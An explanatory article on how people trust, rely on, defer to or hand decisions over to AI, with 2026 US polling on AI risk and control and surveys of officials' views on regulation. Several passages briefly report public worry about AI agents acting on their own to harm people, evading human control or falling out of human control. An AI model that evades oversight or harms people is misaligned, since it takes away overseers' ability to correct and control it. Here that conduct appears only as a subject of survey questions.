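# Attitudes toward AI safety, and whether people should defer to AI

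## What it means to trust, rely on or defer to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or outperform people at a growing number of tasks, including some that take years of professional training. Individuals, companies and governments have to decide how far to accept these systems' output, and which decisions, if any, to leave to them. Their choices depend partly on their attitudes toward AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. People often use the main terms in this debate, such as "trust", "reliance" and "deference", as if they meant the same thing.

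A case from a Boston hospital helps to distinguish trusting AI, relying on it and deferring to it. A patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication was failing. An OpenAI model, working from the medical records, pointed instead to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model was right, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The team never had to choose between the two explanations, because researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran the model on the records of patients the hospital had already treated. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), came out well over a year before the journal *Science* published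 the study, so the model is now old.

### Trust, reliance, deference, delegation and handover

Suppose the model's answer had reached a doctor while the patient was still getting worse. If the doctor expected the model to get cases like this one right, the doctor would trust it. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, whose definitions researchers still use, describes trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help with a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, so the doctor relies on the model by acting on its output, for instance by ordering a heart scan. Lee and See argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action, but that other things get in the way at each step. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes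 more effort than it saves.

The doctor can also rely on the model without trusting it. Missing an inflamed heart is much worse than ordering an unnecessary heart scan, so a doctor who thinks the model has a one-in-five chance of being right might still order the scan. Fear of blame can also lead a doctor to order it. In an online experiment in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants rated radiologists lower for recommending less testing than an AI had, but on average not for recommending more. Outside medicine, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found their instructors and teaching assistants more credible than AI but relied on AI more because of the social barriers to asking a person.

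Something similar shows up in national figures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 American adults in March, 51 percent had used AI to research a topic, but only 21 percent thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Even if everyone in that 21 percent had also used it for research, another 30 percent of adults had done so while trusting it less than that. (Use is a loose stand-in for reliance, admittedly. Someone who checks every answer elsewhere uses AI without relying on it much.)

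Epistemic deference concerns belief. The doctor defers in this sense by believing that lupus is the cause because the model gave that answer, and by giving that answer more weight than their own judgment. If the answer only prompts the doctor to recheck the chart, and the signs of lupus are plain there, the doctor has learned from the model without deferring to it. Deference matters most when nobody can check the answer this way, for example because it depends on a pattern across thousands of records that no physician could reconstruct.

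Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems may already qualify as epistemic authorities, which are sources substantially better placed than oneself to know the truth in some domain. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which also requires that the person correctly recognise the source's advantage and that the source be able and prepared to help. Authority is relative to the person, so one model could be an authority for a first-year resident but not for a leading lupus specialist. Philosophers disagree over whether an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons (the preemption view) or be weighed alongside them (the total evidence view).

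People can believe the model without letting it decide. Delegation means letting an AI make a particular kind of decision while people keep the power to take that authority back, as a hospital would if it let the model order heart scans by itself. Quinnipiac pollsters asked Americans whom they would want to rely on for a medical scan if it were proven that an AI tool read scans more accurately than a human. Three percent chose the AI alone, 14 percent a human alone and 81 percent both together. These answers look like belief without delegation, but respondents could also accept that the AI beats a human and expect the two together to do better still, and some may not have believed the premise.

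In a focus-group study, *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but three patients would choose a radiology practice that used AI to investigate a suspected serious neurological disease, provided that doctors made the final diagnosis. They wanted human oversight, meaning that a person can check, override or stop an AI system. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults that found a similar preference. Seventy-two percent had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

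Handover goes much further than delegation because it gives AI lasting authority over matters that govern society, which people may be unable to reclaim. A hospital that lets a model order scans can switch it off, but a country that let AI systems set its health budget, write the rules for its hospitals and rule on complaints might find after some years that nobody was left with the skill to do those jobs or the standing to take them back. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew a similar line in November 2026, during a dispute among AI companies over ceding decisions to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from beginning to end.

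The line between delegating decisions to an AI and handing them over is not always sharp. Lange warns that specialists who consistently follow an AI may lose the skill to check it. A right to take decisions back means little once nobody can use it, so a long series of formally reversible delegations could end close to a handover.

### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated trust

Underreliance is rejecting an AI when it is right, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. The Boston team would have underrelied on the AI if it had seen the lupus answer and dismissed it. In interviews for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart imaging, clinicians described finding serious coronary disease in scans that the software had reported as normal or low-risk. A doctor who overrelied on the software would have sent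 home a patient who, one clinician recalled, went on to have bypass surgery.

Both failures are older than modern AI. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. Automation researchers call overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". This can cause confusion because in AI safety "misuse" usually means using an AI to do harm.

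A made-up example shows how the two errors trade off. An AI advises a doctor on 100 patients, choosing between two possible illnesses for each. It is right about 90 and wrong about 10, and the doctor does not know which. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, proposes measuring how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both measures suit doctors equally well. Here is how three doctors might do.

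| Doctor | Correct answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Patients diagnosed correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Overrides often | 81 | 6 | 85 |
| Overrides seldom and well | 88 | 4 | 94 |

The doctor who overrides often catches four of the AI's mistakes but also overrides nine correct answers, and ends up with worse results than the doctor who accepts every answer without thinking. Human judgment improves on the AI only if it removes more errors than it adds, which gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI were right about 99 patients in 100, a single mistaken override would cancel out the benefit of catching its one error.

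The doctor who overrides often also agrees with the AI in 87 cases out of 100, which is close to the AI's true accuracy of 90 percent, so anyone who measured only agreement would think that doctor's reliance nearly perfect. Some existing studies have this problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and excluded others that had measured only such things as accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches of decision. It treats appropriate reliance as a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

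Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. A doctor who expects the AI in the example to be right nine times in ten is correct on average. But if the AI is right about 49 of the 50 younger patients and only 41 of the 50 older ones, 90 percent trust for every patient is too low for the younger patients and too high for the older ones. The doctor's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning that it does not track what the system can do function by function. Even a doctor with perfectly calibrated trust would not know which nine of the older patients the AI had got wrong. Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are therefore separate ideas, although *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers largely measure them in the same way.

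A low overall error rate in using AI advice can hide a much higher rate in some situations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams playing a quiz game with help from two AIs. Teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to take up correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one of the AIs supported a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5 percent of their chances to take up correct advice.

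### Fear of AI and distrust of its advice

Trust has so far meant trust in an answer, but surveys on AI often ask about something else. In a second survey, from September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That concern has little to do with whether today's chatbots give sound advice about a rash, so a person could fear superintelligence and still follow that advice without contradiction.

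People may fear advanced AI because they respect its abilities, and someone who thinks chatbots are useless might for that reason not worry about superintelligence. Many people who fear advanced AI worry about alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers or users intend. Lee and See similarly distinguish between trusting a machine for its performance, for the process by which it works, and for the purpose for which its designers built it. A good record of assessing rashes is evidence about performance, but it offers much less assurance about the aims that a far more powerful system would pursue.

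*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about both worry and trust. About 70 percent worried about the potential risks of AI chatbots. Of those asked about health, 67 percent trusted chatbots' health information at least somewhat. If that subgroup worried as much as the whole sample did, more than a third of it must have been both worried and trusting. The two attitudes seem linked. Compared with other people, those who used chatbots at least weekly had about a third of the odds of being worried and more than three times the odds of trusting what chatbots told them. But the link between use and worry may depend on the question. In the Rutgers survey, which asked about AI in general, 48 percent of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans.

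Answer options also affect how British and American trust compare. Quinnipiac's 21 percent looks far lower than the British figure, but it rises to 70 percent if it includes Americans who would trust AI "only some of the time." A high level of concern also does not establish salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter can be very concerned about human survival and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

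### What "encouraging deference" could mean

Someone who proposes that society should encourage deference to AI might mean any of four policies, and driverless cars illustrate them all.

- **Advising people to follow AI.** A road-safety agency could publish crash figures and recommend driverless taxis. People stay free to ignore it, and the advice works, if it works, by changing what they believe.
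- **Designing products that invite it.** A carmaker could make self-driving the default and bury manual control in a menu. Passengers would then rely on the system without anyone having persuaded them of anything. Wording can have an effect too: Lee and See cite research in which software with phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while submissive users preferred a "perhaps".
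- **Permitting AI to decide.** A government could allow cars with no human driver on public roads. Companies and passengers may then delegate the driving, but nobody has to.
- **Requiring it.** A government could ban human driving wherever the machine is safer. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports an argument that leans in this direction: once statistics show that autonomous vehicles are safer, its proponents hold, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all.

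Requirements to use AI vary in strength. In the Rutgers survey, 31 percent of employed Americans said their job requires them to use AI, but an employer can require staff to consult a system without requiring them to follow its advice. The evidence needed varies too. Proof that a model diagnoses better than physicians is a good reason to advise patients to ask for its opinion. It is a weaker reason to make physicians follow it, because a hospital would also need to know whether physicians do more harm than good when they override the model, and whether it could drop the rule if the model got worse.

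Several questions follow, some about facts and some about values. What do the public and policymakers fear from AI, and how much control do they want to keep? When is it rational to believe an AI over one's own judgment, and what do people do with its advice? If an AI makes better decisions than people do, should it make them? Can people safely rely on AI systems to help make AI safe? Should society ever hand lasting authority to superintelligent systems? What do governments already permit, require or forbid, and how much does public opinion influence those rules?

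## What the public thinks about AI risk and control

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want people to stay in control of it. Polls repeatedly found both results in 2026, using different questions and samples. Support for particular policies is much less consistent. The share of Americans who would halt the development of more powerful AI ranges from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds, depending on the alternative offered.

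### Pace, control and catastrophe

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

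Other pollsters got similar results on pace. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", while 16 percent were "not sure". In May, 71 percent said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Almost everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave an opinion, yet the "too fast" share was nearly the same as in Pew's, so undecided people who have to choose may mostly settle on "about right".

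In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of Americans said they were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI, and just over half of that group were very concerned. In the same survey, 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, had the support of 86 percent and the opposition of 9 percent. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 40 percent called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

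In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to choose one, so the first group may also worry about agents. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation think tank's account of its own polling, reports that voters leaned toward economic disruption as the bigger worry when the alternative was AI falling out of human control.

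Americans also do not expect AI to cause harm in every area of life. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and one in June and July. Respondents gave their views on AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life over ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, by 57 percent to 16. Privacy and data security came last, at 6 percent positive and 69 percent negative.

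### Distrust of companies and of government

Few Americans trust the people who now control AI, which matters a great deal for those whose main fear is misuse. Forty-five percent told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29 percent said "not so much". In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to gain more power for themselves, but 71 percent thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, so many people must believe both. Americans are similarly wary of businesses that merely use AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

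The public trusts the government on AI no more than it trusts companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59 percent did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Yet in a March Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

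People can want more regulation from a government they doubt without contradicting themselves, if they think a weak regulator is better than none. They may also have a regulator other than the government in mind. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, asked people whom they trusted with decisions about AI (ITIF, 2026). The most trusted body was an independent scientific or ethics review board, but only 22 percent chose it, and 25 percent were not sure whom to trust. Some of the 86 percent support for "independent safety standards" may therefore come from the word "independent".

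### How the alternatives change the answer

Whether most Americans want to stop building more powerful AI depends on the alternative. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which does research and polling on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21.

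Other polls fit the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down.

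| Survey | What respondents could choose | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose a pause | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

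Between a fifth and a third of Americans seem to prefer a halt over milder measures. Many more would accept one if the alternative were to do nothing. Opinion on local data centres follows the same pattern. Support for banning them fell from 57 percent to 38 percent when the AI Policy Institute changed the alternative from a data centre without AI rules to one whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements.

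Adding a condition to a survey question can also change the result. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette in which 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the June survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Both people who never want superintelligence and people who look forward to it can agree with that statement.

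Polls can also overstate support because some respondents will agree with almost any statement. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a March survey of 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment, and 11 percent disagreed. On the next question, whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29 percent agreed and 57 percent disagreed. A majority opposed autonomous killing under both wordings, but opposition was 18 points higher when it meant agreeing with the statement. The same tendency may also have inflated the 86 percent who agreed, in an AI Policy Institute poll, that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

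Poll results also depend on whether people can choose a middle answer. In September, 53 percent of Americans told a Quinnipiac University poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. Gallup asked about society instead and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both. In that poll, 39 percent said more harm and only 9 percent said more good. The questions are not identical, but the middle answer seems to attract more people who would otherwise have said "more good" than "more harm".

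People give innovation less priority when they have to choose between it and other goals. In the AP-NORC survey, where respondents could rate every goal highly, about half of adults rated promoting innovation as highly important. In the poll that Balara describes, only 19 percent put innovation ahead of protecting the public interest.

### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

Organisations with a stake in AI policy paid for several of these polls, but their results on comparable questions are close to those of other pollsters. The AI Policy Institute found that 56 percent of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and Pew found the same for 52 percent of adults that month. The institute found 78 percent support for mandatory standards over no regulation, which is lower than the 86 percent support for independent standards found by Quinnipiac, a university pollster that does not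 campaign on policy. ITIF and ARI, which have different interests in AI policy, got similar results on lethal force.

Sponsors influence which questions people answer and how the options sound. In the institute's survey, the option of mandatory standards came with specific benefits, such as preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the option of no regulation put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Given that wording, it is unsurprising that only 8 percent chose no regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation's survey, which found voters more worried about the economy than about loss of control, also found them almost evenly split on whether AI would be helpful (42 percent) or harmful (39 percent). That result is more positive than Quinnipiac's, but the foundation polled voters and asked about the future in general, so the difference may not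 be due to bias.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. AP-NORC and Annenberg use panels recruited by random sampling, which gives most households some chance of selection. The AI Policy Institute and the Rutgers researchers used online samples of people who had signed up to take surveys, then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting can correct for too few older people, for example, but not for an unusual interest in technology among people who answer surveys online.

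### Has opinion hardened?

Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has barely changed since, at least on the longest-running survey question. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It reached 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since, including in June 2026.

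Other polls show that attitudes toward AI have recently become more negative. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Gallup's figure rose from 31 to 39 percent over a similar period, but that only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40 percent. Events in 2026 did not obviously push opinion further. In September, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac's figure was 53 percent, slightly lower than in March.

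Americans may feel more strongly about AI without having changed their overall view of it. The share who say AI makes them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers, while overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46 percent.

### Party, age and experience with AI

Overall confidence held steady at 46 percent, but Democrats and Republicans switched places. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Rutgers found that 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans did. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which is an obvious possible cause, though this can't be tested with the survey.

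Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, but the difference is mostly in how strongly they worry. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans said they were very concerned about AI. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89 and 78 percent. The parties can be even closer on policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The gap widens when people are asked to judge the current government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

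Partisan loyalty could still divide Democrats and Republicans on AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. The partisan gap was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points, with 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans saying Harris would have done better.

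Polls conflict on how attitudes toward AI risk differ by age. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and found that young people were the most likely to see AI as risky for society. Other pollsters found the reverse when they asked about concern and urgency.

| Survey | Respondents | View | Youngest group | Aged 65 and over |
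|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | Adults | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 57% (18–25) | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Adults | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 47% (18–29) | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | Likely voters | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% |
| Balara | Registered voters | Regulating AI is extremely or very urgent | 69% (under 30) | 84% |

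The surveys in which older people worry more sampled voters, while the others sampled all adults, which may explain the different results. Young people who do not vote may be gloomier about AI than those who do. The questions also differed between surveys. Expecting harm and wanting the government to act are separate opinions, and in the Annenberg survey the age gap nearly disappeared on regulation, where 74 percent of adults under 30 and 70 percent of those 65 and over thought the government had done too little. Some age groups included only a couple of hundred people, so no single poll is enough evidence that "the young" or "the old" fear AI most.

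People who use AI more expect less harm from it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. Experience may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Even among heavy users, 63 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, half of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew "hardly anything".

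### Which decisions people would give to AI

Most people reject unsupervised AI decisions when the stakes are high, but they disagree about how much AI should help. Between 45 and 54 percent of Americans in the Rutgers survey would keep AI out of decisions such as hiring and parole altogether. Thirty-four percent would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26 percent would allow the same for parole.

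Most people want a human involved in medicine even if the AI is more accurate, as Quinnipiac University Poll found when it asked about scans. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, people were comfortable with AI for impersonal tasks such as proofreading, but less comfortable with it making diagnoses or handling their finances, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026). Few people accept that AI is better when the question doesn't assume it. Gallup found that the share who think AI gives worse medical advice than people fell by five points between 2023 and 2026, but most of that shift was to "about as well", not "better".

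People's answers vary most on the use of AI in war, partly because "using AI" can mean many things. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36 percent supported it. A person can support AI target selection and still want a human to make the final decision, since an officer could approve or reject the targets an AI picks. Generation Z opposed AI target selection by 69 percent to 24, while Americans born between 1928 and 1945 supported it by 47 percent to 32.

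Pollsters have asked less about whether AI should make government decisions. In Annenberg's spring survey, 24 percent of Americans expected AI to improve government services and 31 percent expected it to harm them. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 80 percent of respondents would refuse a job whose direct supervisor was an AI program that set their tasks and schedule. According to Labow, 10 percent of adults had used AI, or planned to, to help decide whom to vote for in the 2026 midterm elections, though the final decision remained theirs.

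Almost all of these figures are American, and they may not describe attitudes in Asia or Europe. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, by the consultancy EY, reports a global survey in which 16 percent of people said that in the previous six months they had used AI systems that acted for them without human intervention. Eleven percent let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. So a minority already delegates some of the kinds of decisions that many Americans are uncomfortable giving up, although a customer can usually cancel a purchase or switch off a banking agent.

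### How firm these opinions are

Few Americans know much about AI, so they may be making up survey answers on the spot rather than reporting real opinions. In a Rutgers survey, respondents judged 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate and scored 48 percent on average, about what they would have scored by guessing on every statement. Daily users scored 49 percent, although 82 percent of them felt they understood the basics.

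Still, people's answers are fairly stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their earlier and later answers on AI's impact on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others, and answers made up at random would give a correlation near 0. Their answers about how often they used AI, a factual question about their own lives, had a similar correlation of 0.66.

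People are less sure who should regulate AI than whether the government has done enough to regulate it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 1 percent were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, but 33 percent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Most of the others preferred the federal government. But when AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose, only 16 percent wanted to stop states from making their own AI laws, and half would let states regulate until Congress acts.

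It is harder to judge how much priority voters give AI, because most of these questions let people call it urgent or important without ranking it against inflation, immigration or health care. A memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll in which 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. That question included a reason to care about AI but no competing issue. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74 percent of voters said AI would become a more important political issue than it is today.

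People are also more likely to see AI as a danger to society than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 49 percent of adults thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24 percent thought it would be for themselves. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30 percent of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete.

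Opposition to building a data centre nearby rose quickly, from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys, while views on regulation and on AI's overall impact hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 72 percent of opponents gave electricity costs as one of their reasons, and 64 percent gave water use. A voter could therefore turn against an AI project, or a politician who backs it, without having thought much about whether people can control AI.

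## What policymakers think about AI risk and regulation

Most American officials who have answered surveys on AI want the government to regulate it, as most of the public does. They agree much less on how to regulate it, and those who work on national security must also weigh the danger of falling behind China. Evidence about officials' views is more limited than evidence about the public's. Politicians rarely answer surveys, and the two most detailed academic studies of them finished collecting data by mid-2023.

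### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships. The first reached 524 officials in spring 2022, and the second reached 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew a new random sample each time, so the results show how views changed across the group but not whether any individual's views changed.

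| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, and among Republicans it went from a minority to a majority. It rose much more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the parties may not have converged.

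Officials' views on specific harms and policies did not change significantly. Across both years, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance in their community and 69 percent expected more misinformation, while 62 percent thought AI would help American innovation. Eighty percent favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72 percent favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Small shifts could have gone undetected because each official saw only five of the 15 policies, leaving about 170 answers per policy each year.

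The gloomier answers about 2100 are harder to interpret because that question also measured the outcome of an experiment within the survey, so something other than the passage of a year may have affected them. Perhaps ChatGPT made AI seem more urgent to officials without changing which harms they expected. Public concern jumped at about the same time, and officials may have been reacting to their voters as well as to the technology.

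Just over half of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

Democratic and Republican local officials expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about what to do. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) found a similar pattern among state legislators. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. No legislators from California or Texas took part. About 43 respondents were Democrats, so sampling error alone could put a percentage for Democrats off by 15 points. Legislators who answer a survey on AI may also care more about it than their colleagues do.

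In that survey, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom wanted looser oversight or self-regulation by industry. The parties also differed on police use of AI, with 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans saying the risks outweighed the benefits. They were closer on driverless vehicles, at 28 and 31 percent.

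Jacobson and colleagues argue that a new issue can turn partisan in four ways:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators from both parties may worry that nobody can see how an algorithm works, but split once the complaint is racial bias.
- **The policy tool.** A duty to notify people that a company is using AI offends few legislators. Reporting duties and larger regulators revive old arguments about the size of government.
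- **The stakeholders.** Civil rights groups on one side and business groups on the other give each party a familiar ally, whereas both parties may listen to academics.
- **The policy area.** An AI bill about policing or insurance inherits the quarrels of that field, along with its lobbyists and habitual solutions.

AI touches so many fields that its advocates can often choose which policy area to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", where a subsystem is a policy area together with the people and ideas that dominate it.

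All four appear in the debate over a 2019 Idaho law on software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were free of bias, and supporters warned especially of racial bias. Some legislators denied that there was any. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers objected that the existing bail system was unfair and that the bill would delay its reform. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then shifted to arguing for transparency, saying that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. An amendment removed the requirement for proof but kept public access to information about how the tools work, and the bill passed unanimously.

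The bill's strongest backer was a trade group for bail insurers, who would lose business if courts released more defendants on the software's advice, so Republicans heard a case for regulation from an industry. A speaker from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The example helped turn a criminal justice bill into one about government use of AI, which interested legislators who had opposed it.

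In 2019, the Illinois legislature passed a bipartisan bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI was assessing their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the parties agreed less in 2019 than the vote suggested, since Republicans may have accepted a mild rule to head off stricter ones while Democrats saw it as a first step.

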